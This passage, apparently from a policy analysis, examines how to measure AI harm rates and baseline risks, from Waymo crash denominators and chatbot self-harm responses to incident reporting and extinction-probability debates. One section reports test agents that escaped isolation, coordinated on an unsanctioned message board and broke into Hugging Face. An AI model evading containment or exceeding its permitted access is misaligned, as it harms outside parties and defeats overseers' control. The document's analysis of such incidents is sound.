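The last column is a number needed to treat, counted in miles instead of patients. It is the total mileage divided by Waymo's estimate of the crashes avoided, such as 841 crashes with injuries. The serious-injury row is based on few events, about 3 crashes compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

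Comparing the two sets of crash records fairly takes a lot of work because they include different kinds of crashes. Waymo has to report any contact that causes damage, and in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human crashes enter the records only when the police file a report, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. So Waymo compares only the more serious outcomes, which both sets of records cover, and raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported 32%. Without that correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

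The mileage must also be comparable, so Waymo counts human crashes and miles only for passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Even here, the regulated company supplies the denominator, because the mileage for Waymo's cars is its own figure. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, also took the mileage from Waymo's website.

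An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, gives similar results. It covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes in those miles that were serious enough for a police report. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

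To get comparable numbers, the researchers in *Rise of the machines* read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that only 22% of the automated vehicles' crashes met or might have met that standard. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless crashes, an analyst counting every report would have found about 5.8 crashes per million miles and concluded that the cars were more dangerous than people.

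These choices matter most in San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's robotaxis had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there than human drivers, while Waymo finds 90% fewer crashes with injuries. The two figures cover different outcomes and years, and Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood may explain some of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the institute's complaint that the patchwork of US reporting rules makes it hard to compare crash rates accurately.

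The denominator is less certain for the industry as a whole, because not every company publishes its mileage. Mengesha and colleagues found that reports of crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that driverless mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. For 2025, they divided Waymo's mileage by its share of the industry, which they took as the midpoint of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using one estimate or the other would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate fell in either case, but the size of the fall is uncertain within that range.

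### Hiring and healthcare, where the denominator is missing or disputed

In an April 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, calls this the denominator problem and says it is much worse outside driving. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, and more than 90% of employers with such software use it for initial screening. These figures don't help much in calculating a rate of wrongful rejection, which requires the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped. Employers don't have to disclose that number, vendors don't report it and no regulator collects it.

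Hospitals keep far better records, but there the difficulty is choosing what to count. Santoro describes three candidates. One is every output the model produces, including the hundreds that may run in the background of a single hospital stay without anyone looking at them. Another is every decision in which AI made a recommendation and a clinician responded. The broadest is every patient encounter in which an AI system was active at all. Suppose a hospital records 20 adverse outcomes involving AI in a year:

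| Denominator | Number in the year | Adverse outcomes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2 million | 0.1 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 100,000 | 2 |
| Patient encounters with AI active | 40,000 | 5 |

The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. If the hospital installs a new monitoring tool the next year, its systems might produce 4 million outputs for the same number of patients. If adverse outcomes rise to 25, the rate per output falls by more than a third, but the rate per encounter rises by a quarter. Patients should care about the rate per encounter, though a vendor would probably prefer the rate per output.

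Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions by having their electronic records flag each one, though most records systems don't do so yet. He also says that even an accurate rate of harm per decision would not show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require comparing AI-assisted care with unassisted care.

His strongest demand is that hospitals break the rates down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway (the course of care a patient follows). The overall rate can fall while one group's rate rises. Suppose a hospital makes 9,000 AI-assisted decisions about insured patients and 1,000 about uninsured patients. Adverse outcomes follow 1 per 1,000 decisions for the insured and 10 per 1,000 for the uninsured, so the overall rate is 1.9 per 1,000. The next year, decisions about insured patients double and their rate stays the same. The number of decisions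 about uninsured patients doesn't change, but their rate rises to 15 per 1,000. The overall rate falls to 1.7 per 1,000.

Few hospitals could publish the full breakdown demanded and learn anything from it, because they have too few adverse outcomes. Four racial groups, two genders, three kinds of insurance and five clinical pathways make 120 cells, so a hospital with 20 adverse outcomes would leave at least 100 of them empty. A hospital could instead look at one characteristic at a time, or several hospitals could pool their data.

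Calculating harm rates by group also requires data on each group's exposure to AI, and company usage logs are a poor source for that. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* compares using them to studying the effects of smoking with data only from cigarette buyers. In the national survey it uses, 73% of US adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. About 30% of Black adults used generative AI for health, compared with 16% of white and 9% of Hispanic adults, though some of these groups were small. A flaw in health chatbots would therefore reach some groups much more than others, even if it were equally harmful to everyone exposed to it.

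### A method for working with bad data

Few areas of AI will have records like Waymo's soon. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to say something useful without them, which is to estimate the direction of a trend and give up on precise levels. It begins with a question in four parts, which they abbreviate to SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk, or which systems or conversations are under study.
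- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm, defined so that it can be counted.
- **Timeframe:** the period, such as a calendar year.

The question is then how many of these events happen per period among these subjects with this opportunity. The subject and opportunity define the denominator and the risk event defines the numerator, so nobody can change either one halfway through without others noticing.

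The analyst next estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. The best is direct measurement, such as crash filings. The second best is a combination of partial sources, such as a survey of how many people use chatbots and a company's figures on what they discuss. The third is a plausible range from experts. If that range covers more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. A conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, so if exposure is guessed, even an excellent count of harms doesn't make the conclusion more reliable than a guess.

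Incident databases play a modest role in counting harms. The number of harms on record is a minimum for the true number.

Finally, the analyst compares how fast harm and exposure grew, and puts the result in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per unit of exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per unit of exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

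If the evidence is not enough to establish either direction, the result is "unclassifiable". Comparing two periods can reduce the problem of undercounting. If a database records 5% of harms in both years, each count is 20 times too low, but the percentage change between them is still correct. It will be wrong if reporting improves between the two years, as it should after a new reporting law.

Mengesha and colleagues often declined to name a trend. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, one annual series of breach reports showed breaches falling from 117 to 50 at large organizations but rising from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector. They named no trend because the mix of contributors to the series changes every year and nobody knows how many attacks failed. They also declined to name one for wrongful arrests after facial recognition and for deepfake investment scams. This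 method will often fail for deliberate harms, because attackers don't report their attempts.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example covers conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a response that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

No public source counts chatbot conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many people have them. They applied OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT, about 0.15% of weekly users, to all US chatbot users, whom they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's test results on difficult conversations of this kind, they inferred that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI replaced and updated its default model.

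| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD database | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| People harmed in those entries, without duplicates and trend pieces | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Relevant conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The estimated number of bad responses grew by two thirds, and the rate fell by a bit over 40%. Anyone who read only the top row would think the problem had grown almost tenfold. The paper prints the ratio behind the fall in the rate as 3/1.7, but it should be 1.7/3.

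The result is classed as "mitigating" even though there were 1.6 million additional bad responses. The paper warns that the category does not measure the scale of the harm. For a legislator, the falling rate is a reason to think that the newer models behave better, and the rising total is a reason to fund more crisis services.

The paper's classifier gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The probability that the rate fell is about 84%, given the error margins the team chose (a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure). The "mitigating" weight is lower because the classifier then shifts weight to "unclassifiable" according to how much of the evidence points the other way.

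Those margins also don't reflect the main source of uncertainty. The classifier treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the team calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by a share. Overestimating the number of users by half would therefore inflate both figures by half and leave the rate unchanged. The rate's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI's test results describe real conversations on ChatGPT and its competitors. OpenAI ran those tests on challenging conversations, so the true share of bad responses in ordinary ones was quite possibly lower in both years.

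The rate of bad responses fell by 0.27, from 0.60 in 2024 to 0.33 in 2025. The number needed is 1 / 0.27, or about 3.7, meaning that there was one fewer bad response for every 3.7 conversations than there would have been at the 2024 rate. Over 12 million conversations, that is about 3.2 million fewer bad responses. On these assumptions nothing improved until August, so the annual average understates the improvement by the end of the year. The rate in the last three months of 2025 was 0.52 lower than in 2024, or one bad response avoided for every 1.9 conversations.

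This number needed to treat (NNT) of 3.7 does not measure the effect of a law or any other intervention, although it would be exceptionally good in medicine. It comes from comparing two years between which the models, the users and public attention to chatbot suicides all changed, and there was no control group.

The estimate of 3.2 million fewer bad responses does not count injuries. Most people who receive a bad response do not hurt themselves, and some who receive a good one do. Nobody knows how many injuries a given reduction in bad responses prevents, so the estimate could correspond to thousands of injuries avoided or to very few. The databases can't supply that number. Mengesha and colleagues treat their lower bounds as showing the same trend as their estimates, but the volunteers' database had only two matching incidents for 2024, and the paper's procedure requires at least three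 in each year before reporting a trend.

### What the reporting rules miss

Laws that require companies to report incidents should improve the count of harms, but only of the harms they define. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention and applies them to ten documented incidents, classifying five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It then checks the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 for the weaknesses found in the criteria. This identifies the kinds of incidents either law would miss, but not how many, because the paper tested its own criteria and not the laws.

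The clearest gap is harm that accumulates slowly. At its peak, the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. Each image alone might rate as a moderate harm, and California's law applies to single incidents. European financial firms, by contrast, must add together computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues' criteria allow the same grouping, and the Grok images were escalated because of it. But the images had middling scores in several categories of harm and did not reach the required severity in any of them, so the result seems to have depended on the assessors' judgment.

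Another gap is that a company may see a danger but not the injury it causes. A developer may notice that its model helped someone with a weapon, but any casualties would occur months later and far away. Most of the reporting duties in both laws apply only after harm occurs. International health rules, by contrast, require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

Some thresholds are also hard to apply, and some exclude a lot of harm. A developer can't tell from its logs whether it has infringed the EU laws that protect fundamental rights. California's numerical thresholds are easy to check, but a breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that legislators wrote the EU's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose, and did not adapt it when they added rules for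 general-purpose models.

The hardest harms for any incident rule to count are those with no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues, summarizing figures from OpenAI, report that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07% of users, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Mengesha and colleagues, citing the same OpenAI publication, give 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning or intent alone. The narrower group can't be the larger one, so at least one paper has probably misdescribed a category. Regulators will struggle to add up figures from five companies if two careful teams can't agree on what one company's published percentage covers.

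For harms like these, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which expect some fraud every month and issue an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would report when the rate of a harm jumped above its usual level. This is sensible, but it needs a denominator, because otherwise ordinary growth in users would trigger a report. It could also lead companies to treat an already high rate of harm as acceptable. Under a tolerance based on 2024, a 60% rate of bad responses to suicidal users would have counted as normal.

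Early evidence on whether companies report serious incidents is limited. Mumtaz and colleagues found no sign of a report in 82.9% of the cases where they considered the EU reporting duty relevant. But they searched public accounts for keywords, and most of the companies did not yet have a duty to report, because the incidents date from 2020 to 2026, before the EU's high-risk duties begin.

*The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, November 2026) calls for a standardized, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Common definitions would fix disagreements like the one over OpenAI's percentages, and outside verification would reduce dependence on what companies choose to disclose. To produce rates, though, the system would have to verify usage as well as harm, and companies may be less willing to share usage data than information about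 their failures.

### One incident or 700

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Even with a perfect reporting system, someone would have to decide how many harms to record for this incident.

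| What the analyst counts | Number | Denominator it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 1 | Tests in which agents might reach outside systems |
| Agents that took part | About 700 | All agents run in such tests |
| Deployments that caused harm | 0 or 1 | Released products, with or without internal tests |

The bottom row is the difficult case for the number needed to regulate, which counts deployments. The agents were in a test, not in a product anyone had bought, so an analyst who counts only released products would record nothing. A rule that covered only released products could not have prevented the attack either.

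Traffic statistics offer a precedent for counting agents. The human benchmarks that Waymo uses are rates of crashed vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts twice. This makes little difference on the road because few crashes involve more than a handful of cars, but in the message board case, counting agents instead of incidents raises the numerator from 1 to 700. Those 700 are 58% of the 1,200 agents on the board. That isn't a rate of misbehaviour for OpenAI's agents in general, because using the board was already part of the misbehaviour.

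For evaluating a rule about containment, it is best to count the incident as one break-in, with the test as the unit of exposure and the 700 agents as a measure of the break-in's size. Because the agents were sharing information, 700 of them provide little more evidence about how often containment fails than one would. A researcher studying how readily a model's agents join an attack already under way would instead need to count the agents that joined and those that had the chance but didn't.

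## Estimating the risk of harms that have never happened

No AI system has yet caused the kind of mass-casualty event that California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws to prevent. The observed rate is therefore zero, which is weak evidence about the true risk. Analysts instead estimate a baseline risk by setting an upper limit from test results, modeling the route to the harm step by step, or asking experts.

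### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any one trial. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which so long a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If a system goes through n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 1%. Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Because the result is only an upper limit, the true risk of a system that passes 3 million trials could be one in a billion, or zero.

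The trials must also come from the conditions for which the risk is being estimated. If a chatbot passes 3 million randomly chosen conversations and one in 1,000 involves a user in crisis, only about 3,000 of the trials tested that situation. The upper limit on the failure rate for those users is therefore 1 in 1,000. Random trials are even less informative about attackers, who keep searching until they find an input that makes the system fail.

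Shared flaws weaken the evidence further. If 20,000 independent products go a year without causing the harm, the upper limit on the annual risk is about 1 in 6,700 per product. If the products all run on one model and would all fail together, the year counts as a single trial, and even ten years without the harm leave an upper limit of 26%.

### Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that high-risk AI systems should need a statistical certificate before release. A public authority would first fix the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the system must cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then run the test:

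1. Software takes a sample input, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how confident the network is in its best wrong answer for each copy.
2. If those scores fit a bell curve, the software uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
3. It repeats this for many inputs, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

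The system passes if the resulting upper limit is no higher than the authority's figure. The test doesn't require access to the network's weights, so a regulator could repeat it.

Levy and Perl borrow a standard from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They apply that figure to an automatic emergency braking system, but they describe the procedure without reporting a measured failure rate. The test could probably never reach one in a billion. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 × 10^18 sampled images, even if the network made no errors. At a million images a second, that would take 73,000 years. Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's limits are "notoriously conservative", and the rule of three, adjusted to 99% confidence, would need only 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

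The bell curve is a problem too. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where exact answers were available, the method's estimates came within 1% of them. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but an error of 1% is ten million times larger than aviation's limit of one in a billion. That limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the network could misread only about one in 10^14 to meet the limit.

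Testing alone can't show that an aircraft meets aviation's standard, because 3 billion hours without a failure would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. Engineers also control how the software is written, trace each requirement through to the finished product, and combine parts with known failure rates. Two independent systems that each have a 1 in 32,000 chance of failing in a given hour have about a one-in-a-billion chance of both failing in that hour.

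### Multiplying the steps to a harm

That kind of multiplication is the basis of **probabilistic risk assessment**, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and other industries, according to Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. The analyst breaks a pathway to harm into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplies. Here is an invented example about an attack on a water system:

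| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year that use an AI model | 1 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Chance that the model supplies help the attacker needs | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Chance that the attacker then gets past the defences | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| Chance that the attack kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| **Successful attacks per year** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 120,000 to 1 in 12** |

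Each step is uncertain by a factor of 10, so at worst, if every guess is wrong in the same direction, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range shrinks to roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. But one mistaken belief, such as about how capable the models are, could push several guesses in the same direction.

The best guess is also lower than the average. If the errors are independent, of this size, and follow a lognormal distribution (the usual skewed curve for quantities that multiply), the average is about 1 in 380. An analyst estimating expected harm should use the average, for the same reason that a committee unsure of p should average the possible risks.

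A rule that made the second step 20% less likely would cut the risk by 20% whatever the baseline, but the absolute reduction could be anything from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 per year. If the rule covered 10 developers, the number needed to regulate would be between 5,000 and 500,000 developer-years.

The method also leaves out any pathway that nobody thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues consider this a particular problem for AI, because an AI system may fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. They recommend estimating in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. For the water system, "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100" reflects the uncertainty better than "0.1%".

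### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

The research organization SaferAI has built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate each risk as:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

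They divide the chance of success into up to 14 stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They estimate every quantity first without AI, then with AI systems that can solve progressively harder tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks.

Murray and colleagues asked human experts about one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people with around $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom of about $100,000. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, each with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their disagreements in a session run by superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions) and estimated again.

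Repeating this for the other eight scenarios was too laborious, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five different experts, supplied those estimates. When Murray and colleagues compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger than the AI's, sometimes more than ten times as large.

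In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, they lowered it. The AI estimator's stated reason was that unreliable tools would get in the attackers' way, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. They calculate the average of each quantity as:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

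Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $1 million but could range from $100,000 to $10 million. The average is $2.35 million. Suppose the estimator then thinks that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, but gives a narrower range of $500,000 to $2 million. The average falls to $1.22 million, so AI nearly halves the damage in the model, even though the estimator believes that it makes a typical attack worse.

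Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they leave out any improvement in defences. At present, the models are mainly useful for showing where experts disagree. For example, the experts' estimates of quantities varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, so data on how many gangs exist and how often they attack would probably help more than another benchmark.

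### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) converts success at laboratory tasks into an estimate of deaths, a step that the trial by Hong and colleagues lacked. The report covers one threat, an individual or tiny group that engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It estimates how many people have the relevant training, what share of them could make a virus, what share would evade the authorities, how many would try, how often an attack would turn into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

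The scenario assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The figures below are midpoints from simulations, with 90% ranges, and assume no new safeguards:

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer such a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
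| Chance per year of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths if an epidemic takes off | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | The same |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Righetti estimates that about 3 in 10 million capable people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try in a given year. For capable science graduates, the estimate is 3 in 100 million, which doubles with AI help. These are probably the least reliable estimates in the model, since hardly anyone has ever tried.

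The ranges overlap, since the midpoint without AI help, 0.15%, is also the bottom of the range with AI help. As in the water example, the average is higher than the midpoint, about four times as high if the simulated deaths follow a lognormal curve.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their midpoints were a 0.1% chance per year without AI help and 0.6% with it. These are close to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had already seen those figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

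Righetti's scenario assumes an effect of 10 percentage points, which is above the upper limit of 6.9 points from Hong and colleagues' trial of mid-2025 models. The comparison is loose, because the trial tested novices rather than science graduates, and newer models might do better.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest survey of experts on AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries and rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

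For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The experts' average probabilities of catastrophe can therefore be read as a baseline risk and a risk under intervention:

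| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | Relative risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | About 43% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% | About 39% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and every risk at least 5% even with the pragmatic efforts.

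These are very large effects for an unspecified package of policies. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask whether any particular measure works, so a legislator can't use the 44% as an estimate of a bill's effect.

The baseline figures are also hard to take literally. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and they never asked respondents about the total. The definition of a catastrophe also covers events of very different sizes, so a bad year for online fraud might fall in the same category as a million deaths. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion during pilot testing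 because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

Saeri and colleagues recognize that people who think AI is dangerous are probably more likely to become AI risk experts and to answer such a survey. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People usually conclude that the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

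### How good the forecasters have been

The superforecasters, however, have a poor record of predicting the pace of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts predicted AI's progress and its dangers. The superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard benchmarks. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, earlier than both groups had expected.

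The forecasters' estimates of harm are not necessarily too low as well. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, one of the few cases where anyone has checked such a forecast, experts and skilled forecasters overestimated how much AI would help the novices. Forecasters can also practise predicting benchmark scores, because the results arrive within months, but nobody has had that practice with catastrophes.

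### Risk thresholds

A **risk threshold** is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be, such as aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The American state laws set no such probability, and Levy and Perl find no major AI framework that states an acceptable level of risk as a number. According to Righetti, OpenAI's internal safety framework classifies $100 billion in damage as severe harm. Righetti calculates that the AI-assisted epidemic scenario would cause at least that much damage.

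Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not a substitute for one. It suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

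Such a limit must specify how certain the estimate has to be. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1% chance per year of an epidemic from a lone attacker. Righetti's estimate without AI help passes at its midpoint of 0.15% but fails at the top of its range, 1.4%. With AI help, the midpoint of 1.05% just fails, but the bottom of the range passes easily. Levy and Perl's certificate avoids this ambiguity by requiring the estimate's upper limit to pass.

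How strict a failure rate is also depends on exposure. One failure in a billion hours is a strict standard for a fleet of aircraft that flies 100 million hours a year, because it allows one failure per decade. For a chatbot that people use for a billion hours a week, the same standard would allow one catastrophic failure every week. A regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among developers. If society would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year from ten developers together, each would get 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, verifying that limit from experience would take 300,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, so the regulator would have to rely on models of the risk.

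Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They doubt that developers can give such guarantees for current AI, because nobody understands the systems' inner workings well enough.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Extinction is the extreme case of a harm without precedent. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard estimates of its probability. Their argument runs as follows:

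1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability has no authority without the evidence behind it.
2. Past cases can't supply that evidence, because there is no set of similar events. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but AI has no equivalent.
3. Theory can't supply it either. Asteroids obey known physics, whereas the risk from AI depends on future technology and on how people govern it.
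4. That leaves personal judgment, and judgments differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.
5. A good track record can't show whom to trust. Imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who does too but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.
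6. The estimates are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are drawn to the field, and because some scoring rules punish a forecaster far more for dismissing a rare event that happens than for exaggerating one that doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development that depend on these numbers, and prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

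Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, rejects the first premise because it would invalidate a large part of existing law. Governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Tokson, a law professor, favours the policy whose worst outcome is least bad when a technology carries a real chance of catastrophe. He also disputes the second premise. Extinction by AI would require several steps, and each has precedents: machines that outperform people at particular tasks, AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, and species that a more capable species wiped out. An analyst can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates.

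Tokson is persuasive on the first premise but not on the second. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is probabilistic risk assessment, with the weakness already described. If each of his three steps could have a probability anywhere from 1% to 50%, the combined probability is between one in a million and one in eight. His precedents show that the steps are possible but don't narrow those ranges much. Choosing the option with the best worst case doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone still has to judge whether the chance of catastrophe is large enough to count.

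Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty. They say nobody can estimate the probability of extinction, but they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase it, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay. Another reader asked what the baseline would be. For an asteroid, it is what happens if nobody intervenes. AI companies already work to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so there is no natural "no safety work" case to compare a policy with.

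The fifth premise is the strongest, and it applies to any very small probability, including Righetti's. The second and third apply much less to Righetti's model, because researchers can count biologists, study past bioterrorists and run laboratory trials. New evidence on any of these points would change the estimate, whereas few participants in the extinction tournament changed their minds after months of argument.

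## Finding out whether a rule changed anything

Nobody can observe the same companies in the same year both with a rule and without it, so researchers estimate the difference with randomized trials, comparisons over time, comparisons between places, and simulations. Most of these methods work poorly for frontier AI, because a few developers sell the same products worldwide and the harms that legislators fear most are rare.

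### How large a trial would have to be

In a randomized trial, a regulator would apply a rule to some companies chosen at random, so that apart from the rule they differed from the others only by chance. California's workplace safety agency comes close to this by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces the agency inspected with 409 similar, eligible workplaces it did not. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The study could measure harm directly because California has many workplaces and injuries are common.

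For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of units in each group must be about:

n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 - p₁) + p₂(1 - p₂)] / (p₁ - p₂)²

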